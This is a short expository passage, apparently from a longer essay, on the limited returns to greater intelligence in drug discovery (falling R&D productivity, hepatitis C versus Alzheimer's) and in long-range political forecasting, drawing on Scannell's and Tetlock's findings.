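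Chemists often estimate that there are about 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, and nobody fully understands how the body will respond to a new one. New kinds of treatment still appear, such as the first approved gene-editing therapy in 2023. But Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. This could mean that good drugs are running out, but stricter regulation and competition from older drugs would also raise the cost of developing each new drug.

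The returns to a smarter drug designer differ greatly between diseases. Existing drugs cure more than 95% of people treated for hepatitis C. Countless untested molecules might also act on the virus, but even a perfect drug could only cure the remaining few per cent, be cheaper or be easier to take. No current drug stops Alzheimer's disease, so a smarter designer could gain far more there, if a good treatment is possible and trials can identify it.

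Long-range political prediction is rich under the two-part definition, because people can't search all the relevant evidence and no known law lets them rule out much of what could happen. Greater intelligence may still improve the predictions only a little. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts and found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Better forecasters might stay accurate further ahead, but small accidents could make events beyond that point unpredictable for anyone. Asking about many countries at once would provide more data, but researchers would still have to wait 20 years to score the first forecasts.
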